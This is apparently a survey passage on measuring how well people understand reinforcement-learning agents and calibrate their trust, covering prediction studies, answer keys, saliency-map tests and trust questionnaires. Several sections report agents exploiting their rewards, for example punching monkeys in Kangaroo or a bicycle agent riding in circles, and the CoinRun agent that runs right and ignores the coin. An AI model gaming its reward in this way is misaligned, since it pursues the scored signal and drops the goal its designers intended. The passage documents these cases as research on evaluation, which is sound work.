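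Only eight people described the paranoia, and all eight were in the half who had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. Since the agent did not seem to attack friends by choice, people without the bars were unlikely to discover the problem. But about 54 others saw the bars and did not mention it. A developer would probably most want to know about this flaw, yet describing it earned 10 points, less than half as much as writing that the agent attacks enemies.

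### Descriptions against predictions

Participants earned one point for each correct prediction of the agent's target. A person who chose a quadrant at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The results varied far more between decision points than between groups.

| Decision points | Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices (at point 5 there was only one enemy) | At least 75 per cent of the group without aids were correct |
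| 4, 7 | An enemy tank threatens a friend, but the agent attacks something else | At or below chance in every group, though people who saw reward bars did best |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacks neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | At or below chance in every group, though the group with both aids did best |
| 6, 9, 11 | Various | The group without aids did best and the group with both aids did worst |

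No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. This is limited evidence against learning, because everyone saw the decisions in the same order and some of the hardest came late. Still, the group that wrote the best descriptions was not generally better at prediction, and at three decision points it was the worst of the four groups.

Anderson and colleagues attribute those three results to overload. They report that participants with both aids, who had far more to read, ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At point 6, one participant with both aids tried to combine the tank's health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. A participant without aids simply picked the enemy with the lowest health and was right.

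That last example also shows how the two measures can conflict. A participant who believed that the agent goes for weak enemies would have answered correctly at point 6, but would lose 5 points for saying so in the final description and miss the 12.5 for knowing that the agent prefers healthy ones. The agent generally preferred healthy enemies, but it chose by adding up six kinds of expected reward, and the sum was sometimes higher for a weak one. Participants could get full marks for the general tendencies without being able to work out that sum.

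The opposite split also occurs, as with the operators mentioned earlier who ran a simulated industrial process well but understood it poorly. Dienes and Berry (1997) review similar findings. One objection is that good controllers keep a system within a narrow range, so they see less of what it can do and have less to report. This objection cannot explain the split in the strategy game, where everyone watched the same 14 decisions.

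People who describe an algorithm's rule accurately can also be better at predicting its behaviour. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a social-media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants practised with feedback, predicted which of two new posts would rank higher, and described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Two coders rated how well each description matched the real rule, from 0 to 3 (weighted kappa 0.85). Participants whose description matched completely predicted correctly 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for those with a strong match and 55 per cent for those whose description was completely wrong. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

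In that study, a complete description was often enough to predict the rankings. Someone who knows that a feed ranks posts by likes needs only to compare two posts' like counts. But 8 per cent of participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the rankings correctly even though their descriptions matched the feed's actual rule weakly or not at all. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns predicted almost perfectly by ranking posts of a certain age lower, because age and pronouns happened to be correlated in the posts they saw. They would presumably fail on posts without that correlation.

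Descriptions and predictions can therefore measure different parts of a participant's mental model, and treating it as one quantity is misleading. A participant may know the agent's general tendencies, know how it weighs them in a particular case, or have a shortcut that works only on the examples shown. The description and prediction scores should agree when the strategy is simple enough for a short description to determine the next action. They can easily disagree for an agent that trades off six kinds of reward, so both should be reported instead of averaged. Researchers should also report each decision point separately, because Anderson and colleagues found that pooling them cancelled out the differences between groups.

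### How predicting first may shape the description

Participants in Anderson and colleagues' study made 14 predictions, justified each one and saw whether it was right before they described the agent. This probably helped them form a mental model, and it may also have affected the model's content. Someone who has repeatedly answered "Which object will it attack?" is likely to describe the strategy as a list of preferred targets.

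In the study by Popowski and colleagues, more than 50 participants wrote that they had added features to their theory after getting a practice question wrong. One started with the time of posting, then added replies, retweets and likes. Participants who wrote long lists like this seldom said how the features combined, which made their theories hard to use for prediction and equally hard to disprove.

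The aids also changed how people made predictions. Over 14 rounds, participants who saw only reward bars supported their prediction about 3.5 times by guessing what the next bars would show, compared with once for those who saw only saliency maps. The reward-bar group also referred to the current state of the game least often, about 9 times compared with nearly 12 for people without aids. By the end, this group had practised thinking about the agent in terms of rewards, and the scoring rules favoured descriptions in those terms.

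Every group made predictions before describing the agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the aids from the effect of practising predictions with them. A future study could separate the two by having half of each group watch the same decisions and write a description without making predictions. Asking for the description before the predictions would be easier, but describing the agent might improve the predictions.

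### Coding with language models

Hand coding is manageable for 124 short answers but not for many thousands, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. The models are better at applying a fixed list of codes than at inventing one. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that published kappas for fixed lists range from 0.46 to 1.0, so a good result in one study does not guarantee another in the next. Typical errors include reading too much into tone and confusing hypothetical events with real ones. Confusing hypothetical and real events would be a problem here, because an account of the agent's paranoia concerns attacks on friends that the agent expects but does not make.

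Popowski and colleagues had people judge how well each description matched the algorithm. They used GPT-4o only to record whether a description mentioned simple features such as engagement or posting time, and only after it had made no errors on 100 answers they had coded by hand.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) applied a stricter rule to 17,930 turns of conversation. For each code, the researchers used a model only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. A mid-priced model failed on two rare codes that required judging whether an idea came from the participant or from the AI they were talking to, but a more capable model passed on both. Testing each code separately would also suit descriptions of agents, where the rare codes may be the most important.

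However, agreement with people does not prove accuracy. Liu and colleagues had five models and three trained people code 2,560 messages from teachers. The average Jaccard index was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models. Yet an education researcher who compared the codings without knowing their source preferred the human version 51.5 per cent of the time and the model's version 48.5 per cent, a difference well within chance. On some codes, the human coders had agreed on a reading that the researcher rejected. The study relied on this one expert, who could also have been wrong, but it shows that two coders may share a mistake. The human coders in the strategy-game experiment may have done so too.

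Scoring errors do the most damage to an experiment when they differ between groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a trial with a true effect of 1.0. The estimated effect was 0.62 when the coder made random errors. It fell to 0.37 with a coder who was more accurate overall but missed events mainly in the treatment group. In a study like Anderson and colleagues', a model that scored any mention of "rewards" as understanding would cause the opposite problem by inflating the scores of people who had seen reward bars.

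In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such errors change a study's conclusion. Across 2,361 social science hypotheses, the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, and the rate approached 70 per cent for results close to p = .05. Current models are more capable and probably make fewer errors, but small experiments on explanations often produce results near that threshold, as happened with the saliency maps here. The researchers also found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than a mix of human and model labels without a statistical correction.

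A simpler use of software is to detect copied wording. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* measured how much participants' wording overlapped with what the AI system had just written, and found that only two of 6,491 turns overlapped by more than 20 per cent. The same check on descriptions of an agent would show how many participants had borrowed their wording from the tutorial or the labels on the reward bars.

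## What counts as a correct account of an agent

To score an account of an agent, researchers need an answer key, a list of statements about the agent that they count as right or wrong. Nobody can read a trained network's reasons directly from its weights, so researchers have to base the key on something else, such as the reward function used to train the agent, its behaviour, the inputs that drive its choices, or its performance. These often give the same answers, but when they don't, a statement can be right under one key and wrong under another.

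### One Pong agent, four answer keys

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down and try to hit a ball past each other. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play against the game's built-in opponent. Their standard neural network won by an average of 16.4 points. The human benchmark is 14.6, and random play loses by 20.7. Saliency maps of such networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of a player that follows the ball.

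But the built-in opponent follows the ball too, so the height of its paddle almost perfectly matches the height of the ball (a correlation of 0.996). Delfosse and colleagues found the consequence in a second type of agent, whose decisions people can read as a tree of simple rules. It compared its own paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both types of agent fell to the level of random play.

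Suppose a participant watches clips of the network in ordinary games and writes, "It is trying to get the ball past its opponent. It watches the ball so that it can move its paddle to meet it. It plays at least as well as a person."

| Basis of the key | Relevant part of the account | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | It is trying to get the ball past its opponent | Right, because this is what earns points |
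| Behaviour | It moves its paddle to meet the ball | Right in ordinary games |
| Inputs | It does this by watching the ball | Largely wrong, because it depends on the opponent's paddle |
| Performance | It plays at least as well as a person | Right in ordinary games, wrong if the opponent is invisible |

Which score matters depends on how the participant will use the account. Wrongly believing that the agent watches the ball doesn't make predictions of ordinary games worse, but a developer who plans to change the opponent needs to know that the belief is wrong.

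The training reward can also differ from what the game's designers intended. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. A participant who knows the game might well describe the agent incorrectly as trying to reach the joey, because that is the goal in the game's story.

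### Telling agents apart by their rewards

The usual solution is to train several agents in the same game on different reward functions and ask participants to tell the agents apart. The researchers wrote the reward functions, so they know which one each agent was trained on. For this reason, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* treats the training goal as an "objective ground truth".

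This works only if the agents behave differently in the clips. An agent that earns points for blue ghosts must eat a power pill first, so a clip that ends at the power pill doesn't distinguish it from one that wants only power pills. Participants may also identify a reward without understanding the agent. In the goal-identification study, one type of explanation listed the rewards the agent expected. Only one of the four goals involved negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign.

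Gyevnar and Towers recommend reward functions that do not overlap, but reward functions that look different can produce the same behaviour.

### Different rewards, same policy

Doubling every reward is the simplest example of a change that leaves the best action the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a less obvious one while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Careless shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a project in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

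Ng and colleagues avoid this by assigning every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and paying the agent for changes in potential. When it moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. A circular ride now brings no net gain, because whatever the agent earns on the way up it repays on the way down. Over a whole game, almost everything cancels:

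F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

This holds if the potential is zero once the game ends. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state s₀, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from positive linear changes such as doubling, can alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

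The earlier Pacman example shows how this affects an answer key. At the junction on Pacman's last life, the agent trained on the game score, here called the Score agent, had a Q-value of 10 for turning left and about 172 for turning right. A second agent, the Nearness agent, trains on the same score plus a shaping reward. The shaping reward uses a potential equal to 90 minus 10 for every step between Pacman and the last power pill, or zero once the pill is gone or the game is over. The junction is three steps from the pill, so its potential is 60.

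With a discount factor of 0.9, the Nearness agent earns an extra 3 points for its first step towards the pill and 2 for its second. On the third step it eats the pill and receives the usual 50 points plus a shaping reward of −80, a net loss of 30 points.

| Agent | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 172 | 162 |
| Nearness | −50 | 112 | 162 |

Both agents turn right and eat the pill, although one gains 50 points at that moment and the other loses 30. If both have learned perfectly and break ties in the same way, they will make the same move in every state, so a viewer could not tell them apart from any clip. HIGHLIGHTS would even select the same clips for each, because it scores a state by the difference between Q-values, which is the same for both agents. A participant who wrote "it likes to be near power pills" would be right about one agent's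 training reward and wrong about the other's, despite having seen the same clips.

Reward bars would show the difference if they included a separate bar for nearness. But that bar would be −60 for both turns, so it would not affect the agent's choice.

Real agents do not learn perfectly, and shaping affects how quickly they learn, so two trained networks would probably differ somewhat. But a viewer could not safely attribute those differences to the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential already added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two learners choose each action with the same probability under nearly all common ways of picking actions, even though their rewards and Q-values differ throughout.

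Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data. Even endless observation of an optimal agent would not distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping or scaling. The agent's exact Q-values would distinguish them, and would determine the expected reward for every action in every state. Researchers who can inspect Q-values are therefore much better placed to write an answer key about rewards than participants are to work it out from clips. It is fairer to ask participants which goals the agent pursues when it cannot achieve all of them.

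### Two experiments on agents' priorities

Septon and colleagues asked roughly that question by having participants say, for each pair of rewards, which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. In the first experiment, four agents each drove a car among other traffic on a simulated motorway. The agents differed in how many points they earned for each kind of driving, but all lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the run.

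| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Keeping to the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second experiment used three Pacman agents. The researchers recruited 164 people for each experiment through Mechanical Turk. After they excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained in the motorway experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment. Each participant saw eight moments of an agent's driving or five moments of an agent's Pacman play. Half of the groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other half saw moments sampled at random from the agent's recorded play. Within each half, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with reward bars.

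In both games, the groups with reward bars judged priorities correctly more often than those with videos (p between .014 and .018 for the motorway, p < .001 for Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS videos beat randomly sampled ones in Pacman (p = .002) but not on the motorway, where Septon and colleagues suspect that the agents had too few ways to behave differently. Among people who had reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall in either game.

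It may have helped with close calls, where the agent had only a slight preference. The table gives the success rates for two such comparisons. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time.

| Correct answer | Sampled videos | HIGHLIGHTS videos | Sampled images with bars | HIGHLIGHTS images with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious puts speed above changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
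| The Blue Ghost agent puts ghosts above ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

No group did better than guessing on the Blue Ghost agent. The agent's Q-values for ghosts and ordinary pills were close together, so a participant who answered "indifferent" may have interpreted the evidence sensibly and still been marked wrong. An answer key that accepts "indifferent" needs a threshold below which a preference counts as indifference.

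Septon and colleagues could not take the answer key for Pacman from the rewards. They had multiplied each kind of reward by a weight to give the agents different strategies. The table compares the resulting value of a single item with the ranking they used as the key.

| Agent | Ordinary pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | Ranking in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts |
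| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, then ordinary pills and ghosts equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, ordinary pills, power pills |

The ranking by value per item differs from the key for all three agents. For the Normal Pill agent, which had the default weights, it is the exact reverse of the key because ordinary pills are so plentiful. Septon and colleagues based the key on Q-values and play before the experiment. This was surely better than copying the reward table, because accurate observers would then have been marked wrong.

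The answer key also gave an advantage to participants who saw reward bars. The bars display Q-values, which are part of the evidence behind the key, while participants who watched videos had to infer priorities from how Pacman moved. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The experiments show that ordinary people can read such bars and draw a general conclusion from a handful of them. They are weaker evidence that these people would understand the agent better in tasks where the bars show less of the answer.

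### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

An answer key about an agent's inputs is harder to write, and researchers have often relied on saliency maps for claims about those inputs. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

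Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: a certain feature is salient, so the agent has learned to represent a certain concept, which results in a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the state of the game and checks whether the result fits the claim. They tested three claims this way, using versions of Atari games that let them move objects and alter the score.

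The best-known claim concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. This is good evidence that the map depended on location and not just on the presence of a tunnel, but it is less direct evidence about aiming, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

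In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pacman, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The score's saliency hardly changed, and its small changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The maps correctly highlighted an input that mattered and that few participants would think to name, but they gave little indication of how the agent used it.

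The third claim came from the researchers themselves, who had the impression from the Amidar maps that enemies became more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency for the five enemies, and moving the enemies had almost no effect (correlations between −0.06 and 0.04). If people who study saliency maps professionally can see a pattern that is not there, an answer key based on looking at maps may contain only the researchers' guesses.

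Experts can also interpret the same play in different ways. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that often won with a shot its opponent could not return. From the play alone, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Saliency maps later persuaded them that it was exploiting the game's predictability, since it paid attention to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. Researchers could test the second interpretation by making the opponent less predictable.

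### Making the key more reliable

The easiest improvement is to write the answer key before collecting data. This prevents researchers from deciding, after reading the answers, that a popular one was right, and it forces them to decide what they are marking. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which scores written explanations of agents, gives separate marks for the agent's goal, its next action and its intent. If an engineer in a rescue game moves south because the next room contains rubble, an explanation that it is moving south to explore an unvisited room gets the action right but the intent wrong. The researchers can mark intent because they know that this agent's policy prioritizes rubble. Most trained networks have no known rule like this to check answers against.

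A key written in advance may also omit something true that nobody foresaw, such as the strategy-game agent's paranoia, a side effect of its training. It seems reasonable to let researchers add such items later if they first check them against the agent and do not know which group the participant was in.

Changing the state of the game is the best way to find out which inputs matter, but the change must not affect other relevant things. Atrey and colleagues call a change that does "fat-hand", and give the example of teleporting the agent to a new position. Making the Pong opponent invisible raises a related problem. The network had never encountered a screen with only one paddle, so it might have failed because the picture was unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

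*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the original. To check that they were easier, more than 120 people practised a game and then played a variation of it. People improved on 13 of the 15 games tested. IMPALA, the standard deep-learning agent that coped best, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Ms Pacman, with a new maze, was one of the two games on which people got worse, so an agent's poor score there is weaker evidence that it had learned the wrong thing.

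Planting a flaw avoids much of this investigation, because the researchers know the cause of the problem from the start. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes a Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own laser cannon. Counterfactual pictures for that agent left the cannon where it was, while those for a normal agent sometimes moved it, a difference that an attentive viewer could notice. However, planted flaws may be more clear-cut than real ones. Participants who know that one of two agents is faulty are also looking for a fault, while users of an agent that seems competent may not be.

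Researchers can also check an account against held-out behaviour, meaning what the agent does in situations that appeared neither in its training nor in the clips shown to users. The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "It wants the coin" and "it runs to the right" fit every training level equally well, but the second better predicts what the agent does in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result, but also found that an agent trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Two agents with the same reward function may therefore need different accounts.

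However, held-out tests can make the marking unfair. Participants who saw only ordinary CoinRun levels could not have known that the agent would run past a coin, and "it wants the coin" was a sensible conclusion from what they saw. Researchers could include a clip with the coin in an unusual place, or give each account two marks, one for whether it fits the clips and one for whether it is true of the agent. If an account earns only the first mark, the problem is probably the choice of clips rather than the viewer's reasoning.

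## What makes trust appropriate, and what rating scales miss

A person who can accurately describe an agent's strategy may still rely on the agent too much or too little. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good explanations give users a good mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust. To test this, researchers have to measure both understanding and trust, and know how much trust the agent deserves.

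### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on.

People do not always rely on what they trust. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People who doubt their own ability may also rely on a machine they do not trust much.

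Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, uses a definition by Jacovi and colleagues in which a machine is trustworthy if it can keep to a particular "contract", meaning what people expect of it in a given task. An agent might be trustworthy for finishing a maze but not for finishing it quickly. Trust is warranted only if it results from the machine's trustworthiness. If a user trusts a capable agent because its display looks professional, that trust is unwarranted, because the user would also have trusted a bad agent with the same display.

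Lee and See give examples of trust that did not match a system's capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse.

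Trust can be based on a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). The Pong agent described earlier performed better than the human benchmark, so someone who knew only its scores would trust it. Someone who also knew that it followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball would be less willing to trust it against a new opponent. This is the main reason to expect that understanding an agent will help people trust it appropriately.

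### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match capability well or badly. The best known is calibration, the correspondence between how much a person trusts a system and what it can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to misuse. Distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. (Miller uses "distrust" for the belief that a machine will fail, which may be correct.)

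Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent agent only slightly more than a bad one.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust a Pacman agent to collect pills but not to escape ghosts. With high temporal specificity, their trust would also fall when the agent entered a kind of maze it handled badly.

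Suppose an agent finishes 90 per cent of open mazes and 60 per cent of crowded ones, and faces equal numbers of each. A user expects it to finish 75 per cent of each kind. Lee and See explain their concepts in words and a diagram, but simple formulas can also express them. For each kind of maze k, let c_k be the agent's success rate, t_k the rate the user expects, and w_k the share of mazes of that kind.

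Bias = Σ w_k (t_k − c_k) = 0.5 × (75 − 90) + 0.5 × (75 − 60) = 0

Average error = Σ w_k |t_k − c_k| = 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 15 points

Resolution = (t_open − t_crowded) / (c_open − c_crowded) = (75 − 75) / (90 − 60) = 0

The user is right on average but wrong by 15 points about each kind of maze, and does not know which mazes to take over. The table compares this user with two others, on the assumption that all three can take over before a maze starts, would finish 70 per cent of mazes of either kind on their own, and take over whenever they expect to do better than the agent.

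| User | Expects (open, crowded) | Bias | Average error | Resolution | Takes over | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscriminating | 75%, 75% | 0 | 15 | 0 | Never | 75% |
| Overtrusting | 95%, 85% | +15 | 15 | 0.33 | Never | 75% |
| Cautious | 80%, 50% | −10 | 10 | 1 | In crowded mazes | 80% |

The cautious user underestimates the agent in every maze but gets the best result, because this user knows which mazes are harder for it. Good resolution can matter more than zero bias for deciding when to intervene.

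Bias also depends on the mix of situations. If four in five mazes are crowded, the agent finishes only 66 per cent of all mazes, so the undiscriminating user overtrusts it by an average of 9 points even though their trust hasn't changed.

An expected success rate is a belief, and in Lee and See's account, beliefs underlie trust but are not the same as trust. But it has the advantage of being in the same units as the agent's capability.

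### Why a high rating is not enough

Most studies instead measure trust with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I am confident in the system". Suppose participants give an agent an average of 4.2 out of 5. That rating may be appropriate for an agent that finishes 90 per cent of its mazes and far too high for one that finishes 20 per cent. Even researchers who know that the agent finishes 75 per cent can't say whether 4.2 is too high, because nobody has established what rating is appropriate for that success rate.

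But they can test whether ratings rise and fall with the agent's capability. Miller therefore argues that anyone studying how explanations affect trust must vary the agent's trustworthiness, for example by adding random errors to its decisions. These invented average ratings show why.

| | Capable agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Explanation A | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Explanation B | 4.0 | 2.4 |

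Explanation A would look best in a study that included only the capable agent, because it raises trust the most. But it raises trust in the weak agent just as much, so it is merely persuasive, whereas explanation B helps people tell the two agents apart.

High trust is not necessarily overtrust either. Lee and See cite an experiment that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those with low scores. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

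Miller also objects that questionnaires measure perceived trust, which does not always match what people do. He recommends also giving participants a real choice about whether to rely on the agent, with something at stake, as in the agent comparison task. He still sees value in ratings, because an explanation that made people rely on an agent they said they distrusted would not be a good one.

### A formula based on agreement

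Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, avoid ratings by comparing people's answers with those of a machine-learning model and with the truth. As Miller presents it, their measure of trust is:

T = I(person's answers; model's answers) / I(person's answers; correct answers)

Here I is mutual information, or how much you can learn about one set of answers from another. The original formula divides both quantities by the time the person took, but the time cancels out. A score above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, and a score below 1 too little.

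For yes/no questions with balanced answers and errors, I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of answers that match. If a participant agrees with the model on 90 per cent of questions and is correct on 75 per cent, T is 0.53 / 0.19, or about 2.8. This participant has apparently adopted many of the model's wrong answers.

The formula can misjudge people who know the answers themselves. Suppose an expert is correct 95 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 77 per cent of questions, which gives a T of about 0.3. By this measure the expert appears to distrust the model far too much, although following it more often would produce worse answers. Miller also points out that the formula measures agreement, not reliance, because a person can reach the same answer as a model without depending on it.

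### The scales in use

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report that became a journal article in 2000. It has 12 statements on topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity, and many later scales borrow from it.

The scale is less well validated than its popularity suggests. According to an expert review in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database (2025), the developers tested single words, but the finished scale consists of full statements. They did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

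Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This matters most when researchers conclude that participants "trusted" an agent from an average above the midpoint. Comparing two groups is safer if the skew affects both equally, although scores near the top of the scale leave little room for a difference.

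The scale also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them. The ratings fitted a model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust better than a one-dimensional model, which fitted poorly.

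Combining trust and distrust scores can hide important differences. Suppose one person gives 4 out of 5 to both the trust and the distrust statements, and another gives 2 to both. If the researchers reverse the distrust scores and average everything, both people get 3. The first person may trust the agent in open mazes and be wary of it in crowded ones, which would be appropriate for the agent above. The second may have no strong opinion.

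Hoffman and colleagues adapted items from Jian's scale and others to make a trust scale for explainable AI. Their separate questionnaire about satisfaction with explanations includes one of the statements most relevant to calibration: "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. But users who trust the system too much would probably agree with it too, because they do not know their judgement is wrong.

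### Prediction and trust in StarCraft II

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, measured both understanding and trust. Their agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions. The researchers drew a graph of which parts of the game affect which others, and a program learned the size of these effects while the agent trained. The program could then answer "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions. If a user asked why the agent had built supply depots and not barracks, the program would answer that more supply depots were preferable because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

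The experiment had 120 participants, divided equally among four conditions. Two groups saw causal explanations, with one group's more detailed than the other's. A third group saw a simpler explanation of which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth saw only the game. After five clips in which they could ask questions, participants watched eight more and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know". Finally, they filled in Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale.

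| Explanation | Average prediction score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = .006) and the group that saw relevant variables (p = .034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 points, but few participants seem to have used that option, since giving it no points barely changed the averages. The causal group made about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, compared with about 4.2 for the group with no explanation.

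The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in how confident participants were in the agent or how predictable, reliable and safe they considered it. The causal explanations had high average ratings, but with 30 people per group, the true difference would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations for even a simple comparison of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The causal group could predict the agent better, yet did not rate it as significantly more predictable.

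Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before their trust grows, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was a poor player, the causal explanations may have worked well, since people who understand a poor player should not trust it more. The experiment cannot show which account is right because it used one agent and did not compare the ratings with how well that agent played. Madumal and colleagues hypothesized that better understanding promotes trust, whereas Hoffman and colleagues had proposed that it promotes *appropriate* trust, and these hypotheses predict opposite results for a weak agent.

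### Trust ratings in recent studies

Researchers still often report trust ratings without a measure of capability to compare them with. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) convert a trained network's policy into a simpler form, such as a decision tree. They gave 50 people a tree for the game Ms Pacman and four game states, each described by the values of numbered features. Participants followed the branches to work out the tree's action, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5.

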